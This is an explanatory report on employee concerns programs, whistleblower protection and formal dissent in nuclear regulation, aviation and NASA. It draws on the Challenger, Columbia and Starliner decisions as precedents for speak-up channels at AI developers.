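# Employee concerns programs in nuclear power, aviation and aerospace as precedents for AI labs

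## What a speak-up channel is and what makes staff trust it

A speak-up channel is any way for staff to report a safety concern and have it examined. Examples include a telephone hotline, an office that investigates complaints, and a right to appeal against an engineering decision. Nuclear plants, airlines, aircraft makers and the US space agency NASA have built and rebuilt such channels, often after an accident showed that someone had known of the danger but that this knowledge had not led to action. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem.

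Setting up a speak-up channel takes little more than a phone number and a policy. Staff will bring serious matters to it only if they find it credible, meaning they believe it is safe to use, will examine their concern fairly and can change a decision. An honest and competent office can still lack credibility if staff don't believe it is honest and competent.

Oversight differs across the industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear plants and can fine a plant's owner or revoke the license. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and airlines. NASA largely oversees itself. Its *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook* (NASA, 2020) puts the agency under four internal councils of senior leaders and sets out its own checks and balances. AI developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, which are rules on which model capabilities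 require which safeguards, under laws too new to have much of a record. The nuclear rules may also change. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal of July 2026 that would amend, among much else, Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which also contains the rule against punishing nuclear workers who report violations.

### Why bad news starts low and stalls

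People who work with a machine every day tend to see its faults before inspectors do. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* calls the knowledge and experience of nuclear workers "the first line of defense against accidents". *Speaking Up (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes an airline where, within three weeks, three flight attendants separately reported that they had been standing during landing when they should have been strapped in. A committee compared the reports and found that all three events had happened on the same flight segment, and that the company's procedures were a primary cause. John Woodring, the FAA inspector who described the case, thought the company would otherwise have assumed the employees were at fault and disciplined them.

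Staff would naturally take a concern to line management, the supervisors who direct their work and answer for its schedule and cost. For a supervisor, passing the concern upward can mean a stopped job, a missed deadline and a bill. Those consequences are certain and soon, while the accident the warning might prevent may never happen, so even a supervisor acting in good faith may play the concern down. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia wanted NASA's engineering authority to have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost" (quoted in Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner 2023, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*). Senior managers can add to the problem, and NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* traces the silence of whole workforces partly to their fear of negative feedback.

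Employees often don't raise a concern even with their direct supervisor. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees about whether they could take problems to their bosses. Thirty-four recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Asked why, 30% of the sample mentioned fear of being labeled a "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% damage to working relationships, 25% the feeling that nothing would change, and 22.5% retaliation or punishment. Most people gave more than one reason. The interviewees were part-time MBA students, many of them in finance and consulting, and they had mostly kept quiet about a colleague's competence, the way work was organized, or pay. A reactor operator who sees a cracked pipe might feel a stronger duty to speak, but might also have more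 to lose.

One of their findings probably applies more widely than the percentages. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew of the same issue and were just as uneasy about raising it, and several had learned to be silent by watching what happened to somebody else. The nuclear industry calls this a chilling effect, in which an event or practice makes staff other than its target afraid to raise concerns. A manager who punishes one engineer may silence a department, but the effect can also occur without punishment. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* gives as examples a procedure that makes problems harder to report and a bonus scheme that rewards low numbers of reports.

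### Four kinds of report

An ordinary problem report goes into the normal system for getting things fixed, and filing one shouldn't take courage. According to Rosenkrans, the flight attendants' manual at Alaska Airlines listed 20 situations in which they had to file a report, including defective safety equipment.

A concern raised outside line management goes to someone who does not direct the reporter's work. The three flight attendants sent theirs through an aviation safety action program (ASAP), an agreement to respond to accepted reports with correction instead of punishment. Their reports went to an event review committee, on which the airline, the union and the FAA each have a representative. At a nuclear plant, a concern may go to an employee concerns program (ECP), a company office that receives and investigates concerns outside line management.

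According to Hyde and colleagues, NASA defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision or action that a person judges to be against the agency's best interests and important enough for higher management to review. An engineer could file one after arguing unsuccessfully against flying with a known thruster fault, if they still think the project is wrong. Everyday technical disagreement does not count, and projects should settle it themselves. Unlike a problem report, which tells managers something they may not know, a formal dissent challenges a decision by managers who already know the facts. NASA has reason to take dissent seriously. Its *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges mishaps in which people had technically sound differing views that decision-makers never heard.

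A disclosure to a regulator or the public takes the matter outside the organization. The NRC uses "allegation" to mean a claim of wrongdoing or inadequacy in regulated activity that has been made to the agency but not yet established as true. For example, a technician makes an allegation by calling the NRC's hotline to report that a plant has falsified its maintenance records. Telling a newspaper instead would be a public disclosure, and the technician would lose some protection because the NRC may then confirm the technician's identity.

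One concern can pass through several channels. For example, if a supervisor doesn't act on a problem report, the employee who filed it might take it to the ECP and, if still unsatisfied, call the NRC. Each step tends to be harder on the employee and to leave the employer with less control, so both have a reason to want the early steps to work.

### Anonymity, confidentiality and the law against retaliation

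The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it and keeps the name from others, while nobody knows who wrote an anonymous report. People often use the two words interchangeably. The NRC accepts allegations without a name and gives them the same type of review, but it cannot telephone an unknown person to ask which valve they meant or to tell them what it found. Withholding a name also doesn't guarantee anonymity. Many of the agency's telephones display the caller's number, which staff may record, and in a small team the content of a report may be enough to identify its author.

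Confidentiality has limits. NRC staff share the name of a person who raises a concern only with colleagues who need it, but the agency may release the name if public safety, a court order, Congress or an enforcement hearing requires it. Confidentiality is practically impossible when the complaint is that an employer punished somebody for speaking up, because an investigator cannot ask a company why it dismissed an engineer without naming the engineer. The NRC therefore does not normally investigate such complaints from people who insist on confidentiality.

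For these people the protection has to come from law. Protected activity is conduct, such as reporting a possible violation, for which the law forbids an employer to punish an employee. For nuclear workers the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011) lists the main kinds:

- giving the NRC or the employer information about a possible violation
- refusing to take part in an unlawful practice, once the employee has pointed out the illegality to the employer
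- asking the NRC to take action against the employer
- testifying before the NRC, before Congress or in certain other official proceedings
- helping with any of these

The NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* records that, after a licensee disputed the point, the agency answered in 1986 that employees who report safety concerns internally are protected even if they have had no contact with the NRC. This matters because a law that protected only reports to the regulator would encourage employees to bypass the managers best placed to fix the problem. The document includes "nuclear safety problems" in its list of what an employee may safely report, but most items on the list depend on a breach of a legal requirement. A rule with similar wording would protect much less in an industry with few binding requirements.

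Retaliation, which NRC documents also call discrimination, is a harmful employment action taken at least partly because of protected activity. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the branch of the Labor Department that handles these complaints, lists examples in *Whistleblower Protection for Nuclear Industry Workers*. They include firing, demotion, blacklisting, denial of overtime, threats, and transfers that hurt a person's chances of promotion. Under the regulation, employers can still discipline someone who has reported a concern if they have legitimate reasons, so many disputes depend on the employer's motive, which is hard to prove. The NRC can penalize the company but cannot get anyone their job back, but the Labor Department can order reinstatement and back pay if the worker files a complaint within 180 days.

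### Five questions to put to any channel

Channels with similar names can work very differently, and a company's description of its own channel seldom makes clear the differences that matter to someone thinking of using it. Five questions help bring out those differences.

1. Who receives the concern? The project's own supervisor knows the equipment and has a reason to play the fault down. An outsider lacks the motive and often the knowledge too. The NRC (2017), in its brochure for workers, encourages them to go to their own management first, on the ground that the plant's operator is the most able to ensure safety. Even when a technical allegation comes straight to the agency, it may ask the plant's owner to evaluate it, with the name removed. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group known as POGO, objected to this practice in a letter to the NRC. It argued that the agency should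 do most of the investigating itself, since it can issue subpoenas and would largely avoid the risk of exposing the author. POGO also reported a widespread feeling among plant guards that the NRC was "in the pocket of the licensee". Whether or not the guards were right, people who feel that way will not call.

2. What protects the person who raises it? The answer may be a law, a hidden name, an agreement not to punish, or some mixture. None of them reaches everything that people fear. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, labels and spoiled relationships came up more often than retaliation did, and no agency can order colleagues to go on trusting somebody.

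3. Who can force a change? *Stifling Dissent* (2020), which compares dissent channels at US federal agencies, separates those that only make sure leaders hear of a disagreement from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. The latter exist mostly at agencies where the disputes are technical. Some agencies also allow an appeal against the first answer. At NASA a dissenter can carry the matter up level by level as far as the Administrator, the head of the agency. A channel that ends with a note to the manager who made the decision gives little comfort to the quarter of interviewees who thought speaking up was futile.

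4. How does that person learn the outcome? Without an answer, an investigated concern and an ignored one look the same from below. The NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* makes "timely feedback to the originator" part of its description of a workplace where staff feel free to raise concerns. The agency's own target for its simpler allegations is to finish the evaluation within six months and then to report its conclusions to the author. Security sets a limit here. If a concern points to a weakness that many plants may share, the NRC withholds the specifics of its evaluation even from the person who reported it.

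5. Who outside can see whether the channel works? Those who run a channel have an interest in thinking well of it. The NRC publishes data on the allegations it receives, and Alaska Airlines sent the FAA a quarterly report on its flight attendants' program. Such figures are awkward to read, however. A fall in reports may mean that the plant is safer or that the staff are more afraid.

### How far the evidence goes

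The largest body of data on internal reporting comes from companies in general. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms, all supplied by one provider of reporting systems. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. In an earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in system use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. They found no sign that heavier internal use was associated with more reports to regulators.

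They read this as a sign that reports let managers deal with trouble early, and conclude that a high count does not necessarily mean a bad firm. That is plausible, and it gives managers a reason not to treat a quiet hotline as good news. But the evidence is only an association. The firms that used their systems most were also older and more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used theirs less, so good management could explain both the greater number of reports and the fewer lawsuits. The reports also cover harassment and theft as well as workplace safety, and lawsuits are a poor proxy for reactor accidents.

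NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in employees' silence. This finding is relevant to the question of who can force a change, but the experiment did not compare channels. The most informative comparison would be between plants with one kind of channel and similar plants with a different kind or none, but hardly anyone has made it.

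The remaining evidence is mainly case histories and administrative data, and the case histories are biased toward warnings that proved right. After a disaster, investigators search the files and find the memo that predicted it. Nobody searches the files of uneventful flights for warnings of disasters that never happened, so the share of warnings that prove right is unknown. A channel that works leaves even less evidence, perhaps only a replaced part. Confidence in any single design feature therefore has to come mostly from finding it in more than one industry, and from staff who name it as their reason for reporting or keeping quiet.

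## Overruled engineers at NASA: Challenger, Columbia and the right to formal dissent

A warning is overruled when the people with power over a decision hear it and go ahead anyway. Other warnings never reach those people, either because the person who sees the danger keeps quiet or because somebody who hears of it doesn't pass it on. Protection from punishment may bring out an engineer who is afraid to talk, and a second reporting route may carry a message that others have failed to pass on. Neither does much about a manager who already has the facts and has decided, so somebody else needs the power to reopen the decision.

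NASA lost two space shuttles, with seven astronauts aboard each. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and Columbia broke apart during its return to Earth on February 1, 2003. Engineers had raised concerns about the danger before both accidents.

### The O-ring warnings of 1985

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. From December 1982 NASA classed the seal as Criticality 1, meaning that NASA no longer counted on the secondary ring and that a failure of the seal could destroy the vehicle.

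In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two of the joints between booster segments, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, found that the grease behind the rings had turned black. Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring stays in contact with the metal as a joint opens. In flight the ring had well under a second to seal the gap. At 100°F the ring kept contact in the test. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

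On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. The memo appears in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Boisjoly called the policy of flying while studying the problem "mistakenly accepted", warned of a catastrophe with loss of life, and asked for a dedicated team. Lund responded three weeks later by announcing a task force. By October, though, Boisjoly was complaining that management gave the team too little support, and his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with "HELP!" Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seal. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

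NASA had warnings of its own. Its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters, and in July 1985 managers there imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold that lasts until somebody resolves a problem or shows why it won't recur. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, then waived it six times in a row. His superiors didn't know about the constraint or the waivers, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to them. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor had shrunk to a single chart that didn't mention temperature by the time it reached the top review. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although work on a fix was continuing. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, explained that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

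In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials at NASA headquarters on every case of O-ring erosion. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require action before the next flight, but Thiokol and Marshall had ended it by advising that it was safe to continue flying.

### The teleconference on the eve of launch

The Rogers Commission reconstructed the evening of January 27 from the testimony of those on the line. Times are Eastern.

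1. In the afternoon Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for the next morning was below freezing. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, who asked for a recommendation and wanted engineers, not program managers, to make it. Marshall and Thiokol held a first call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood of Marshall heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting the next level of management. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into, and decided not to.
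2. At about 8:45 p.m. a larger call began. Thiokol's engineers went through their charts, and Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage at 53°F had been much worse, but when pressed to quantify his concern he said he couldn't.
3. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, for his view. Kilminster would not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy disputed their reading of the data. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.
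4. At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, which became thirty. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior manager in Utah, told the room that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued again, with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they could not get anybody to listen. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager decided among themselves.
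5. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.
6. McDonald, still at Kennedy, went on arguing for a delay. The answer he got was that it was not his concern. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle program, about the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings.

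Aldrich did not hear of Thiokol's objection before the launch, and neither did Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, Gene Thomas, the launch director, or the director of the Kennedy Space Center. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, was told at 5 a.m. that there had been a concern but that everyone now agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, he explained that the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell the launch officials.

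All three kinds of failed warning occurred in one night. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, Marshall's managers did not pass the matter up, and the engineers kept silent when Reinartz asked for disagreement. Boisjoly explained that he felt he had had his say and that management was entitled to take an engineer's advice and then decide. He did not attribute his silence to fear. Marshall's managers had not heard the argument in Utah, because Thiokol had muted its line. They took the silence as agreement, although the people most likely to object were sitting beside bosses who had just overruled them.

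### Who had to prove what

In an ordinary readiness review, the contractor has to show that its hardware is fit to fly. Boisjoly and Lund both testified that this time they had felt obliged to show that it was unfit. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund said, and he admitted that he did not notice the reversal until days later.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a flight is safe, because missing data lead to a launch if someone must prove the danger and to a delay if someone must prove the flight safe. Thiokol had no flight experience below 53°F, and the coldest test Mulloy could name of the O-ring together with its protective putty was at 40°F, so nobody could prove that the joints would fail. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, told Boisjoly that five of Challenger's joints had held, so a proof that all of them would fail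 would have been wrong.

Mulloy argued that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch rule on joint temperature the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said that with a limit of 53°F, NASA might not be able to launch until April. A space program that delayed launches for every late concern would seldom fly. But the delay under discussion that night was short. In the first call, Thiokol had talked of waiting until noon or the afternoon.

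The evidence on temperature also looked weaker than it was because the managers left out the flights without damage. They looked only at the seven earlier flights that had shown heat damage or soot at the O-rings, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The resulting plot, reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, has a rough U shape. The coldest flight had the most damage, but the warmest of the seven also had more than those in the middle.

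| O-ring temperature at launch | All flights | Flights with damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |

All four cold flights had damage, compared with three of the 20 warm ones, or 15%. Counting only the seven damaged flights hides this pattern, because four were cold and three were warm. If temperature had no effect and damage had occurred on seven of the 24 flights at random, the chance that the four coldest would all be damaged is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. That somewhat overstates the case, since the line between cold and warm was drawn after looking at the data, but the pattern is hard to attribute to luck.

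Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley went further in the 1989 article from which Cherry took the plots. They fitted a statistical model to the 23 earlier launches whose boosters had been recovered, and estimated that the risk of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature forecast for the launch. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to at least 2%. The 31°F estimate extrapolates to 22 degrees below any previous flight, and the three statisticians made it knowing that the launch had ended in disaster. Even so, it helps explain the argument on the telephone. At a risk of 13% the joints would most likely have held, so no engineer could have proved that the launch would fail, but hardly anyone would call such a launch safe.

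Edward Tufte, who writes on the display of data, blames Thiokol's engineers for not drawing the full plot, which he believes would have stopped the launch. In the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, an anonymous lecturer replies that the engineers had tried to get the launch temperatures for all the flights but did not have them. The engineers also argued from more specific evidence than a count. At 53°F, soot had blackened up to 110 degrees of a ring's circumference, while at 75°F it had left a light gray mark over 30 to 40 degrees. The full plot would probably have helped them, but managers who wanted proof could still have objected that it had no data below 53°F.

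### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

The Commission learned of the teleconference from McDonald, according to the Online Ethics Center's sketches of the participants. After he and Boisjoly testified, Morton Thiokol moved both men to lesser jobs. When the Commission's chairman and members of Congress protested, the company restored McDonald and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Its management assured Congress that it was proud of the employees who had testified. Boisjoly's career did not recover. Colleagues shunned him, and he went on sick leave and then left the company. He sued it without success and spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics. In *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, Boisjoly wrote that neither NASA nor his former employer had adequately rethought how it judged risk.

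No channel for raising concerns protected McDonald or Boisjoly. Politicians rescued McDonald during a highly publicized accident inquiry, and an engineer whose case drew less attention could not have counted on their help. What happened to Boisjoly probably discouraged others at Thiokol from speaking up.

### Columbia: three requests for a photograph

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. A piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA case study based on the accident board's report (NASA, 2011). NASA's film analysts spotted the strike the next day, but no camera had recorded what it did to the wing. Three groups of engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, which military satellites might be able to take.

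Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed launch film, asked Wayne Hale for military images of Columbia in orbit. Hale, a shuttle manager, had the necessary clearance and knew the procedure. Lambert Austin, of the shuttle's systems engineering office, approached the military separately. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer on the team assessing the debris strike, sent his request through the engineering organization at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in text published by Spaceflight Now, counted Page's request as the first of three and listed at least eight further "missed opportunities" to discover the damage.

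According to later NASA slides, the requests took different paths and shuttle program managers shut them all down, which confused the debris team and started rumors. Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, reported that NASA had officially withdrawn one request, that a headquarters official had turned down an Air Force agency's offer of help, and that the leader of the mission management team had not known of the three requests. In the board's fuller account, this leader, Linda Ham, did hear that somebody wanted pictures. She asked several managers whether there was a formal requirement for the pictures, found none, and ended the effort without speaking to the debris team.

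Here too, the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers, who had to show that the wing was probably in danger and that they needed pictures before they could get them. Around January 22, Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal the wrong answer, "bordering on irresponsible" (SpaceRef, *Draft email from Rodney Rocha regarding possible damage to Columbia*, 2003). The draft also cited the posters around the site that told staff to speak up if something was not safe (*Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern*, 2003).

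Rocha never sent it. Spaceflight Now reported that the draft listed 14 recipients and that, according to a handwritten note, he instead discussed its contents in person with some engineers and managers. He told the board he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Like Boisjoly, he had made his case once, been refused, and regarded the decision as management's. A photograph might not have saved the crew, but the board thought a risky rescue by the shuttle Atlantis could have been possible if managers had understood the damage early.

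### Normalization of deviance

Managers had seen foam come loose and O-rings erode many times before the accidents. This pattern is central to sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses at length. Vaughan uses "normalization of deviance" to describe a gradual process in which people notice a departure from the design, examine it, find a reason to accept it, and then treat it as the new normal when judging the next departure. On her account, the managers of 1986 were mostly following their organization's rules, which by then allowed a damaged seal.

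The figures for O-ring erosion fit this pattern well. The original design allowed for no erosion. When erosion appeared, the engineers calculated that it could not exceed 0.090 inch, and a test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inch missing, a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inch. On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch and never sealed. Managers attributed this to a flaw in the leak test, changed the test, and kept flying. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next shot seem safer.

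Foam had a similar history. In October 2002 a piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers declined to record the incident as an in-flight anomaly, for the first time with foam from that spot. They assigned it for study instead, with an answer due only after the next launch. During Columbia's flight Ham called the reasoning that had cleared that launch "lousy", but she had not questioned it at the review. NASA was then working toward a February 19, 2004 deadline for a space station milestone, and headquarters had given staff a screensaver that counted down to it.

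The main objection to Vaughan is that her explanation, in which everyone was following the rules, excuses individual managers too easily. Marshall broke a rule when it kept the launch constraint from higher management, and the demand that Thiokol prove the danger departed from custom. The deviance had also not become normal for everybody, since Boisjoly's memo attacked the accepted position six months before the accident. In Vaughan's favor, Mulloy had demanded a full history of the O-ring damage early in 1985 and had imposed the constraint, which he is unlikely to have done if he was set on hiding the problem. The two views are compatible. Gradual habituation explains why the risk looked acceptable in 1985, but it explains much less well why managers pushed back so hard when the people who knew the seal best told them that it wasn't.

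People who have accepted a fault step by step are poor judges of a complaint about it, so a reporting channel needs to take the complaint to somebody who did not take part in the earlier decisions.

### What NASA changed, and what each remedy can compel

After Challenger, NASA created the NASA Safety Reporting System, similar to the one it runs for the airlines. An employee or contractor sends a report to an outside company, which removes the sender's name and forwards the rest to NASA's safety office. The system can make that office look at a hazard, but it cannot halt a launch or order a test.

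NASA's confidential reporting system was in place in 2003 but did nothing for Columbia, mainly because of how it was designed. It handled written reports on lasting hazards, which made it too slow for decisions during a 16-day flight. More importantly, it was meant to reveal hidden hazards while protecting the reporter's identity, but the mission's managers had already discussed the foam strike, and Rocha had made his request under his own name. He needed someone who could overrule the program and order a photograph.

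One of the three things NASA added after Columbia was the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a group of specialists with its own budget. Staff anywhere in the agency can bring it a problem, and it can run its own tests and analyses without asking the project for money. That would have helped Boisjoly, who had been trying for months to get more data on O-ring resilience. But the center's findings are recommendations, which a project can decline to follow.

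Technical authority goes further by making engineering, safety and medical officials whose pay and budget don't come from the project responsible for the technical requirements. A project manager needs their agreement to depart from a requirement or accept a remaining safety risk. If the risk is to people, they or their representative must also consent. In 1986, this arrangement would have changed Lund's position the most. He was both head of engineering and a member of the company's management, so Mason could ask him to change hats. A technical authority has no management role to switch to. The arrangement's weakness is that a manager who disagrees with a refusal can take the dispute to the next level.

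The dissenting-opinion procedure gives a similar right of appeal to staff who hold no such office. The people who disagree jointly write down the facts they agree on, each side's position and the reasons for it. Managers one level up, from both the project and the technical side, then decide, and the dissenter can appeal again. Someone senior therefore has to answer on the record. The procedure also addresses the reason Rocha gave for his silence, because it allows staff to go over a manager's head without breaching etiquette.

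NASA's program management rules limit the procedure's value, especially in an emergency, because they allow a manager to proceed at risk while a dissent is being appealed, as long as the next level of management knows. This is sensible for a dispute over a drawing, which the project can redo. But a launch cannot be undone, so an appeal that arrives afterwards is too late. Before a launch, safety therefore depends on the technical authority refusing to agree or a senior official choosing to wait.

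### Starliner and the complaints of 2025

The Crewed Flight Test of Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to carry NASA astronauts to the space station, tested these remedies on a real decision. Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams took off on June 5, 2024 for a mission of 8 to 14 days. The capsule had propulsion trouble and temporarily lost some of its ability to maneuver as it approached the station. Boeing argued that the capsule could still bring the two astronauts home. In August NASA's leaders decided not to use it for their return because they could not predict the thrusters' behavior with enough confidence. The capsule returned empty in September, and the astronauts came back on a SpaceX craft after about nine months in space.

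In that decision, nobody had to prove that the thrusters would fail, whereas in 1986 the engineers had been expected to prove that the seals would. The capsule landed safely, but that is not evidence that the decision was wrong, just as a successful Challenger flight would not have shown that the seals were sound.

NASA's later investigation was much more critical of the mission as a whole. A team chartered in 2025 finished its report that November, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*, and NASA published it in February 2026. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) noted that the investigators blamed NASA's own leadership and culture as well as the hardware. According to Scientific American, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman told reporters that the most troubling failure was in decision-making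 and leadership, which if left alone could produce "a culture incompatible with human spaceflight". Boeing said the report would reinforce work already under way, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

NASA also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) pointed out that Challenger and Columbia are in the same category. The comparison is somewhat misleading, as nobody on Starliner was hurt. The timing is more revealing, because NASA applied the label some 20 months after the launch. When it released the report, NASA acknowledged that Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights had also run into difficulties. Technical authority and formal dissent had existed for well over a decade by then, but they did not keep the agency from putting two people on board. They may have contributed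 to the cautious decision in August, but the thrusters had already failed in flight, and doubts are much easier to press after a visible failure.

Some NASA staff also feared that the remedies were eroding. In July 2025 current and former employees published the Voyager Declaration, which they called a formal dissent, as an open letter to the acting Administrator. Most of it opposed cuts to budgets, missions and staff. But the signers also objected to any change in technical authority made for reasons other than safety, and complained of a culture of silence that they saw as a retreat from the lessons of Columbia. They were a self-selected group with a wider political grievance, so the letter is weak evidence of how most of the workforce felt. Many of them withheld their names, and those people were unlikely to use NASA's dissent procedure, which requires a dissenter to sign a position and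 defend it to senior managers.

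## Safety conscious work environment: what the NRC expects of nuclear employers

Many employees would be too afraid to use a procedure like NASA's. Since 1996, the NRC has pressed nuclear employers to address that fear by maintaining a safety conscious work environment (SCWE, pronounced "skwee"). The NRC's policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) describes this as a workplace where employees feel free to raise concerns, both with their own management and with the NRC, without fear of retaliation.

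Whether a plant meets the definition depends on what its staff feel. A plant that has never punished anyone fails to meet it if staff expect punishment. So does a plant where people talk freely to their supervisors but are afraid to call the NRC.

An SCWE, in which employees are willing to raise concerns, is only one part of safety culture, according to the NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), though people often confuse the two. The NRC described safety culture in 1989 as "the necessary full attention to safety matters". Safety culture also includes putting safety ahead of production, following procedures and making cautious decisions. The difference mattered at Morton Thiokol, where engineers argued openly against launching Challenger and managers still recommended a launch.

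### Expected, but not required

The NRC describes an SCWE as "expected, although not required by regulation". An employer therefore breaks no rule merely by running a plant where workers are afraid to raise concerns. Punishing a worker for raising one, however, is illegal under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and, at reactors, under section 50.7 of the NRC's regulations. An NRC (2007) notice lists ten parallel rules for other kinds of license.

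The policy grew out of a review that the NRC began in 1993, after questions about how well it protected people who brought it concerns. Some commenters found the 1995 draft's passages on concerns programs and contractors too prescriptive, and in the final text the NRC stressed that no licensee had to set up a concerns program. Others feared that the draft would discourage people from contacting the NRC by telling them to go to their employer first. The NRC deleted a sentence on employees' duty to inform their employer, but it still expects that employees will normally have done so by the time they contact the agency.

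### One complaint, two agencies

Suppose that on February 1 a technician tells her supervisor that the plant skipped a pump test its license requires. On March 3 the plant dismisses her, giving a poor attitude as the reason. She can go to the NRC, which can penalize the employer, or to the Labor Department, which can compensate her, or to both. The NRC's test of retaliation has four parts:

1. She engaged in protected activity. Telling an employer about a possible violation qualifies.
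2. The employer took an adverse action against her, which a dismissal plainly is.
3. Those responsible for the action knew about the protected activity.
4. The protected activity was at least part of the reason for the action.

The fourth part is usually the hardest to prove. It would help her if her appraisals were good until February, if her employer dismissed her in an unexplained hurry, or if it treated colleagues with the same supposed fault more leniently.

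The NRC first requires her account to support a reasonable inference that all four parts are true, which lawyers call a prima facie showing. In 2024, 41% of reactor discrimination concerns met this standard, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. The NRC may then offer her and the plant mediation. It drops the case if they settle, and otherwise it can investigate, which may take up to a year. A finding of retaliation can lead to a fine or the loss of the license.

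She has 180 days from the dismissal, until August 30, to file a separate complaint with the Labor Department. If she waits for the NRC past that date, she may lose her claim. The department can order reinstatement, back pay and compensatory damages, as the NRC notes in its parallel rule on transporting radioactive material. The NRC can investigate at the same time, but it decides whether to do so based on the merits and significance of each case. If the Labor Department finds in her favor, the NRC may also ask the plant what it is doing about the effect on her colleagues.

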